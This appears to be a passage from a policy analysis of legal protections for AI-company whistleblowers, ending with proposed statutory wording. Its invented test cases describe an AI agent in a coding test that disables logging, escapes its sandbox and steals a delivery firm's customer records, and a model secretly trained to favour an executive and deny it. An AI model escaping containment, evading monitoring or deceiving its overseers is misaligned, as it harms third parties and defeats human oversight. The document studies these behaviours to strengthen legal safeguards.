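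A data engineer who suspects that a model is secretly loyal to the chief executive has more reason than usual to skip the internal report. The engineer should tell their lawyer whom the model seems to favour, since auditors will need the name. They should also send the report to two recipients who answer to different people, such as a state attorney general and an opposition member of Congress, in case one is an ally of the chief executive.

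### Support organisations

Many employees will want to know whether their worry is reasonable before they pay a lawyer. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them ask experts a question anonymously, without sharing confidential information. In its example, an employee whose company does not publish its safety tests asks only whether a lab should publish them. A very specific question could still identify the person asking it. The service deletes conversations after 21 days without activity, and it can refer people to an organisation where legal privilege covers what they reveal.

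The LASST AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund gives grants for legal costs and has lawyers who offer free, privileged advice. Such funds choose their cases and set the size of each grant, so an employee cannot count on getting one. Established whistleblower groups often lack AI expertise, which AIWI offers to supply.

Psst.org, a nonprofit that helped produce the Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, offers an encrypted "safe" for workers' information. Its staff can look for other people with matching concerns before anyone goes public. This could help expose a power grab, where an engineer, a lawyer and a director may each have only part of the evidence.

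### Comparing the recipients

| Recipient | Legal protection | Technical competence | Power to act | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Good in California and New York for the matters their laws list | Limited; New York is building a specialist team | Can demand records and sue over broken laws | Fairly low, but a lawsuit may reveal the source |
| Federal agency | Good for securities reports to the SEC; otherwise depends mostly on state law | One small testing centre; little elsewhere | The SEC can impose penalties; the testing centre cannot | Moderate; higher if the accused has allies in the administration |
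| Congress | Good under some laws, unclear under SB 53 | Few technical staff | Hearings, subpoenas and publicity | Moderate to high, since members can speak freely |
| EU AI Office | Strong for staff in the EU; doubtful for staff in the US | Has technical specialists | Can demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies | Low with the anonymous tool |
| Outside evaluator | Usually none in the US | High | None, and needs the company's permission to see its systems | High if the company can trace the contact |
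| Support organisation | Privilege for talks with its lawyers; otherwise little | Varies | None directly | Low if the employee shares nothing confidential |
| Press | Usually none in the US; conditional in the EU and UK | Varies | Publicity | High |

In the United States, technical reports tend to be least protected when they go to the recipients most likely to understand them. An evaluator such as METR could read the engineer's logs in an afternoon, but contacting one may be risky. Korbak and colleagues say their dismissal has left former coworkers afraid to speak, and at least one of those dismissed links it to contacts with METR. A lawyer can partly solve this by sending the report to a state attorney general and suggesting an evaluator the state could hire.

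A covered employee may be fully protected when reporting a danger to an official who has no power to act on it. Officials who can act on a report of fraud do not necessarily have legal power over other dangers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

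### Whether any US body can assess a technical report

The best candidate to receive a whistleblower's report is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department division that tests new AI models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has relevant expertise but is poorly equipped to handle such a report. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

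Its independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become so involved that CAISSI staff were asked to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. Supporters think closer ties could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. The arrangement is a serious risk for an employee reporting a power grab by an executive with friends in the White House.

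CAISI may well count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, so the law would probably protect a covered employee who reported a catastrophic risk to it. But CAISI cannot order a company to delay a release. The Energy Department's laboratories can assess models' knowledge of nuclear weapons, but that is only one kind of danger. No American body now has the expertise to assess any technical AI report as well as the power to act on it and independence from the White House. A state attorney general who hires outside experts comes closest.

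One model for a better recipient is NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Since 1976 it has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers and removed their names before sharing the lessons. An AI version would also need a way to pass reports of urgent or deliberate wrongdoing to an enforcement agency, because sharing anonymous lessons would not stop an attempt to seize power.

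### Trade-secret immunity

The federal immunity for trade secrets, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), lets a whistleblower show confidential technical material to certain people. The text, in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, protects an individual from liability under any federal or state trade-secret law for a disclosure made:

- in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law"; or
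- in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding.

An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may also give the trade secret to their lawyer and use it in court, as long as every document containing it stays under seal. Employers must also notify contractors and consultants of the immunity. Because the immunity covers disclosures made "indirectly," an engineer's lawyer should be able to pass test logs to an attorney general. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or private evaluators, or reports of a danger that breaks no law.

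The immunity covers only trade-secret claims. It does not clearly prevent a company from suing for breach of a confidentiality agreement, and it does not protect an employee who breaks into files. An engineer who opens a dataset with a colleague's password could be liable for doing so even if the dataset proves the report is true.

Courts have also differed on how early the immunity can end a case. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the insurer Unum's lawsuit against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because the court did not yet have enough facts about how he meant to use them. Grimes's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a court that granted immunity to a fired manager whose lawyer had received company secrets under a court order. Employees are safer if they briefly write down, at the time, which violation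 they suspect and why the lawyer needs each file.

### Classified information

Stricter rules apply to classified information, and more AI employees may have to follow them as their companies take on defence work. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon led the head of its robotics division, Caitlin Kalinowski, to resign in 2026. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* quotes her saying that "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation. She could say that in public because it was an opinion about a known deal, but she could have been prosecuted for revealing classified details, whatever her motive.

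Suppose an employee with a security clearance finds that a model used for military planning hides information from its operators. If the finding is classified, the employee may not share it with a state attorney general, an evaluator, a journalist or even their own lawyer unless that person is cleared to receive it. Trade-secret immunity does not change this. The employee can describe the problem to a lawyer in unclassified terms or ask for a lawyer with a clearance.

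The ordinary route is to report to an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct within a government department. For urgent concerns about intelligence work, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The weak point is that the agency head can withhold the complaint, as the acting director of national intelligence did in 2019. He kept a complaint about President Trump from the committees for about three weeks after the deadline, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible.

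Federal law also forbids defence contractors to punish employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to an inspector general or a member of Congress. This could already protect some AI employees without S. 1792. But the law excludes much intelligence work, and a company might argue that it does not cover the special prototype agreements that the Pentagon has used with AI companies.

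### Disclosing secrets in tiers

Companies' strongest concern is that a well-meant report could expose model weights, security gaps or dangerous knowledge to rivals and criminals. A log that proves monitoring has failed may also show how to evade it, and each copy of a sensitive file gives hackers another target. A foreign intelligence service could pose as a support group and invite frightened engineers to send it files.

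Tiered disclosure reduces the danger by matching what people receive to how securely they can keep it:

1. Any lawful recipient can have a plain account of what the company did, with dates and the location of the evidence.
2. Only vetted officials and experts with secure computers can have logs, detailed test results and descriptions of security gaps.
3. Model weights, working attack tools and weapons instructions stay at the company, where cleared inspectors examine them.

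Most reports could begin with the first tier. For example, an attorney general does not need access to a model's weights to ask why a company told the state that a failed test had passed.

The system fails if the company denies the plain account and nobody qualified can inspect the evidence. This is likely in the United States without CAISSI or something better. The system also works badly against a secret loyalty, because a chief executive could show inspectors a clean copy of the model. If officials in the administration are part of the plot, they may control who gets a clearance. Companies can still object that a rule about tiers cannot physically stop an angry employee from posting everything online. Safe recipients would at least give most employees less reason to do so.

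### Testimony to the Senate

In September 2024, two former OpenAI insiders testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. William Saunders, a researcher who had signed the "right to warn" letter, said there were long periods when weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He disclosed this hidden safety failure without giving details that a thief could use.

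Helen Toner, the former director, told senators that many people inside the leading companies took seriously the prospect that AI could be as capable as humans within years, while outsiders often dismissed it as marketing. She urged Congress to require more transparency and to protect whistleblowers.

No federal law followed. But eight months later Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, became an original sponsor of S. 1792, whose definition of an AI security vulnerability fits what Saunders described. The testimony may have influenced the bill, though staff and advocates had already been asking for such a law for months. Both witnesses had left OpenAI before testifying and could not be fired, so their experience is a poor guide for current employees.

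### Public resignations in 2026

At least four senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publicly quit within a week in February, according to Tech Brew (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which she feared would exploit what users had confided to it. The public learned about their values and doubts, but not about any hidden safety failure, and no policy change is known to have followed.

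Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had a much larger audience. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees then supported parts of his account. One of them, the alignment science lead Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His statement was more informative than another outside warning because he was responsible for the work.

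The political effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to judge. The break-ins by AI agents had alarmed Congress since July, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked the government for ways to slow development, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it credits Coxon with bringing senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together behind a bill that would let regulators block catastrophically dangerous models. Days after Coxon left, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still stalled.

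In October David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow in scale as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson gave the public an informed account of how launches worked, but this is not known to have led to any specific reform at OpenAI.

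An employee who resigns and publishes only opinions takes less legal risk than one who publishes logs, but gives a regulator less to investigate. Resigning also ends the employee's access to the evidence. A chief executive planning a power grab might welcome the resignation of an engineer who suspects it, so the engineer may do more good by staying until an investigator has secured the records.

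## Testing the laws on two cases

Two invented cases show how far these laws would protect an employee. Both take place in March 2027 at the same private company in San Francisco, a developer large enough for every part of SB 53 to apply.

In the escaped-agent case, an AI agent taking a coding test on 1 March finds a badly configured server, switches off the logging and reaches the internet. It copies customer records from a parcel-delivery firm, which spends $40,000 on repairs without learning who broke in. Nobody is hurt. The engineer who maintains the test environments discovers the escape the next day. On 9 March the AI company's managers decide to tell neither the state nor the delivery firm. They have the server fixed and restart the tests at once, although the company's published safety framework promises a containment review after any escape.

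In the case of the loyal model, a data engineer finds 4,000 training examples that teach the company's internal model to steer readers towards decisions that favour the head of research, and to deny doing so. Staff use the model to draft board papers, screen job applicants and review code. The head of research has the power to approve training runs and approved the run with these examples under a misleading name. The board does not know, and nobody outside the company uses the model.

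### The escaped agent

The engineer would naturally complain that managers hid the escape, but hiding it may be legal. Nobody was hurt, so under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the escape is a reportable incident only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A court might see the disabled logging as that kind of deception or as an ordinary fault.

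If the escape counts, the company has until 17 March to report it, so the managers' decision on 9 March does not yet break the reporting rule. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect someone who warns only that a critical safety incident might happen.

The engineer has a much better complaint about the restarted tests. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so skipping the promised review violates state law. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the violation to the attorney general, and the report would have to describe the escape. If the company had promised nothing about escapes, the engineer would probably have to rely on the deception argument.

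The engineer is probably also a covered employee under SB 53. But a $40,000 break-in is weak evidence of a catastrophic risk, so the framework is a better basis for a report under that law too. The company would have to be careful about penalizing the engineer afterward, because under California's SB 497, a penalty within 90 days of a protected report is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer can rebut the presumption. Ganz and Koch recommend that other legislatures copy SB 497.

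An engineer in New York could report the weak containment as a danger to public safety, without telling the employer first, because the managers already know. In London, the engineer could rely on the breach of the framework, because British law counts breaches of foreign legal duties. In Paris, the engineer could cite the AI Act's duties to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. S. 1792 would probably help the engineer, though the company could argue that fixing the server was an appropriate response.

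The managers may have had a decent reason to stay silent, since publicity could attract attackers before every similar server is fixed. That is a weaker reason for not telling the state, because it keeps incident reports out of public records.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the case much simpler. Its reporting rule covers any loss of control, whether or not anyone is injured, so the company's 72 hours to report would have run out on 5 March, four days before the managers met. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin mentioned a real AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment. She said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

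### The loyal model

The data engineer must first find a law that the head of research has broken. No California statute plainly forbids training an internal model to favour a manager, so section 1102.5 offers no obvious protection.

SB 53 protects reports of some dangers that break no law, but the engineer may not be a covered employee. The law lists three kinds of catastrophic risk, and only one, a model evading control, might fit this case. The engineer could argue that a model that deceives the company is evading the company's control. The company could answer that the head of research controls the model on the company's behalf.

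Even if the engineer won that argument, a single incident would have to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. Someone could take over a company or rig a government's decisions without injuring anybody. A collapse in the company's share price would not count towards the $1 billion.

New York law has no such threshold, but it still requires an illegal act or a danger to public health or safety. S. 1792 also covers dangers to national security, but a model that never leaves the company is unlikely to pose one. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, including harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole". That definition fits a power grab better than a count of deaths does, but the act applies mainly to models on the European market.

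The United Kingdom probably offers the best protection. British law covers reports that a person has failed to comply with any legal obligation, and a senior employee who deceives the board has very likely breached a duty to the company. The data engineer would also have to reasonably believe that the report was in the public interest, and the company might dispute this by calling the matter an internal quarrel.

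The table assumes that each engineer works where the law applies.

| Law | Is the engineer covered? | Can they report the escaped agent? | Can they report the loyal model? | Outside recipient | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes, as a breach of the framework | Uncertain; needs a broken statute or regulation | State attorney general | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
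| California, SB 53 | Test engineer: probably. Data engineer: uncertain | Yes, as a breach of the framework; uncertain as a catastrophic risk | Uncertain as a breach of the framework; probably not as a catastrophic risk | State attorney general or a federal authority | Court orders and legal fees; damages not spelled out |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Probably | Uncertain | State attorney general | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees |
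| S. 1792, if Congress passed it | Yes | Probably | Uncertain; probably not while the model stays inside the company | Any member of Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
| EU directive | Yes | Probably | Uncertain | AI Office | Interim relief, full compensation |
| UK law | Yes | Probably | Probably | A member of Parliament or the right regulator | Uncapped compensation |

### Why the loyal model fares worse

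Most of these laws measure danger by physical harm or financial damage. The harm in a power grab is that someone gains control they should not have, and by the time anyone is injured it may be too late to reverse the takeover.

The laws are also hard to apply when the wrongdoer has authority. The FRONTIER Act would make any "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights a reportable incident, even if it harmed nobody. If a junior researcher secretly trained the model to favour a friend, the company would have to report it. If the head of research did the same, they could claim the change was authorised, because approving training runs is part of their job. The bill's definitions do not specify whose approval counts. SB 53 also uses the word "unauthorized", but requires a company to report such a change only if it causes death or bodily injury.

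Another gap in SB 53 is that it leaves out crimes that a person directs a model to commit. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a think-tank report on hidden changes to AI models, describes an advanced secret loyalty as one that makes a model scheme for someone without needing a trigger. If a model with such a loyalty to an executive stole billions of dollars on its own initiative, the theft might fall within SB 53, but it probably would not if the executive ordered and supervised each step.

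A report about the loyal model is also more likely to reach an ally of the accused executive. SB 53 lets California's attorney general pass covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The attorney general must first consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the law does not require a check on whether the executive has allies among the recipients.

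A fine for retaliation normally falls on the company, but in this case the company is one of the executive's victims. Ganz and Koch would make individual officers and managers who retaliate criminally liable. Gitau and colleagues also propose civil fines for individuals of up to $10,000 per violation, which would do little to deter a senior executive with millions in shares.

California's process for updating SB 53 will not fix these problems. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so legislators would have to decide on their own to revise it.

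### Routes that may still work

The data engineer's best hope of protection in California lies in the company's own safety promises. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes "by internal or external parties". If the framework says that two people must approve every training run based on an accurate description, the misleading name would breach that rule. Section 1102.5 would then protect the engineer for reporting the breach, whether or not the engineer is a covered employee.

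The company might reply that the staff who published the framework did not know about the secret training. That could be a defence to a charge of making a false statement, because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. It would not excuse the company for failing to follow the framework, which SB 53 penalises separately. But the attorney general's case would then be about a broken approval rule, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The attorney general would have no clear power over the attempt to gain control.

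The FRONTIER Act would weaken this route if it displaced SB 53. It keeps the duty to follow the framework but omits the words about internal parties. Its main ban on false statements covers reports on models that a company is deploying, but the loyal model has never been released outside the company. The largest developers could also be fined for misrepresentations in the reports they file after an outside assessment, but the engineer would have to find a misrepresentation in one of those reports.

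Other areas of law could help if the facts were slightly different:

- Securities fraud. Private companies may not lie to investors when they sell shares. If the head of research told investors that the board controls all internal models, the engineer could write to the SEC. Silence alone is usually not fraud.
- Directors' and officers' duties. Deceiving the board to gain control probably breaches the duty of loyalty that senior officers owe a company. But section 1102.5 protects reports of broken statutes, rules and regulations, and in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, this duty comes mostly from court decisions. New York's section 740 includes judicial decisions in its definition of law, so the engineer would have a better argument there.
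- Charity law. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation controls the business, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets. An OpenAI executive who secretly turned a model to personal advantage might be misusing those assets. This argument is untested, and it would be no use at Google or Meta, which no charity controls.
- National security. If the company sold the loyal model to the Pentagon, the engineer could plausibly report a national-security danger under S. 1792. Existing law already protects employees of federal contractors who report an abuse of authority relating to a federal contract.

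A sale to the government would therefore probably help the engineer more than any other change to the facts, but it would also do much more damage if nobody spoke up.

S. 1792 would not protect the engineer for reporting the broken framework, because the bill covers only violations of federal law. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding violations of state AI laws. They also recommend protecting people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal, or who help a colleague make a report. Protection for helping a colleague would matter if the data engineer needed someone in security to confirm which account had started the training run.

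### Changing one fact

If either engineer were a contractor, both California laws would probably not apply. The laws of New York, the EU and, in many cases, the UK would still offer protection, as would S. 1792. A researcher at an outside evaluator would be worse off, because their contract is with the evaluator, not the developer. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill's ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence a person's work through a written contract, whether or not it pays them.

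If the engineers worked in Texas, they would have very little protection. LawAI reads California's protections as applying only to people whose employment contracts are governed by California law, so the engineers would need to check theirs. Texas courts make an exception to at-will employment for someone dismissed solely for refusing to commit a crime, but that exception covers neither report. Few other states have added protections. In August 2026, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed enacted laws on AI developers only in Illinois, New York and Virginia, and the title of Virginia's law refers to independent verification organisations, not whistleblowers.

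Neither engineer would be protected under American law if they told only an evaluator, and the lack of protection would hurt the data engineer more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which auditors found a model's hidden goal only when they had its weights and training data. An evaluator who can only query the loyal model may therefore need the data engineer's help to find anything. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give licensed evaluators access to their staff, but it would not protect staff for what they told the evaluators.

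If the loyal model worked on classified military plans, the danger to national security would be much easier to show. But the engineer could no longer take the details to a state attorney general, only to officials with the right clearance, and some of those officials might be the executive's allies. Classified work would also make the escaped agent harder to report, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

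An official might also press the company to punish a whistleblower. H.R. 5578, a bill in the Congressional Record for 2026, would protect contractors when a federal employee orders the reprisal.

### Earlier attempts to cover abuses of power

No American law or bill appears to explicitly protect reports of insider power grabs. The nearest wording is in a 2025 bill that would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes scheming by models and serious erosion of civil liberties and competition. A power grab could easily cause such erosion, but a list of incidents for government tests does not stop a company from firing an employee who reports one.

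A policy paper from IAPS defines AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes to a model, and the data engineer needs to report something close to a breach of it. The paper's four recommendations cover security exercises, technical standards, information sharing and research funding, but not whistleblowers. Its call for programmes to detect insider threats could work against the engineer, because their copying of training data may look like theft.

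The Foundation for American Innovation argues that every institution now able to test government AI for secret loyalties belongs to the executive branch. AI companies depend on the executive for contracts and export licences, so officials could test for other people's secret loyalties and leave out their own. The foundation wants Congress to give the job to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a similarly independent body. Such a body would also be a good place to send the data engineer's report, though the proposal does not mention protecting people who make such reports.

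Ganz and Koch would protect whistleblowers who report danger to public safety, health or national security, whatever the cause of the danger. This would remove SB 53's list of three pathways. It would cover reports about a person who directs a model to commit a massacre, but it would not clearly cover reports about an executive who quietly takes control of a company.

### Wording that would close the gap

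A legislature could add a provision along these lines to SB 53 or S. 1792:

> An AI developer may not punish a worker for reporting facts that the worker reasonably believes show that someone has:
>
> 1. trained or altered a model to put a particular person's or group's interests ahead of those of the developer or its customer, and hidden this from the board or the customer;
> 2. used deception to get round the developer's rules on who may train, change, use or monitor its models, in order to gain control over them; or
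> 3. used the developer's models to help anyone gain or keep government power unlawfully.
>
> Approval by a person who stands to benefit does not make the conduct authorised. The worker need not show that anyone suffered injury or financial loss.

Workers should be able to report to an independent director, a state attorney general or any member of Congress, so that no single ally of the accused could suppress a report.

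The loyal model fits the first two items, but much ordinary business fits none of them. For example, a bank that buys a chatbot trained to recommend the bank's own loans knows about that training, and a chief executive who openly persuades the board to grant more power over releases hasn't deceived anyone. Researchers sometimes train a disloyal model to test whether auditors can detect it, and the law should exempt them if they record the work as an experiment.

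Companies could still object, rightly, that the phrase "illegitimate power" is too vague for a statute. Executives compete for power all the time, and courts would have to decide which ambitions were legitimate. A government could also use such a law to harass a company it disliked.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for basing its whistleblower rules on an undefined term, "severe risk". It also warned that the framework's phrase "critical safety incident" could cause the same problem as a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years.

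The proposed wording avoids most of this difficulty because it covers hidden training, deception and unlawful acts, which courts can investigate with records and witnesses. Federal law already uses a looser standard to protect civil servants who report an "abuse of authority". A mistake would also do less harm than in criminal law. As Bullock and Arnold say of S. 1792, an employer can comply simply by not retaliating, and nobody goes to prison because a worker's report was protected.

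Some vagueness would remain. An engineer who borrows a colleague's login to finish an urgent experiment has arguably used deception to gain control of a model, and a coworker facing dismissal might report it to gain protection. A precise definition would also miss some abuses, since an executive who told the board everything and won its support could use an internal model against the public in ways that no law yet forbids. A cautious legislature could begin with the first item alone, which would be easiest to define and would still protect the data engineer.
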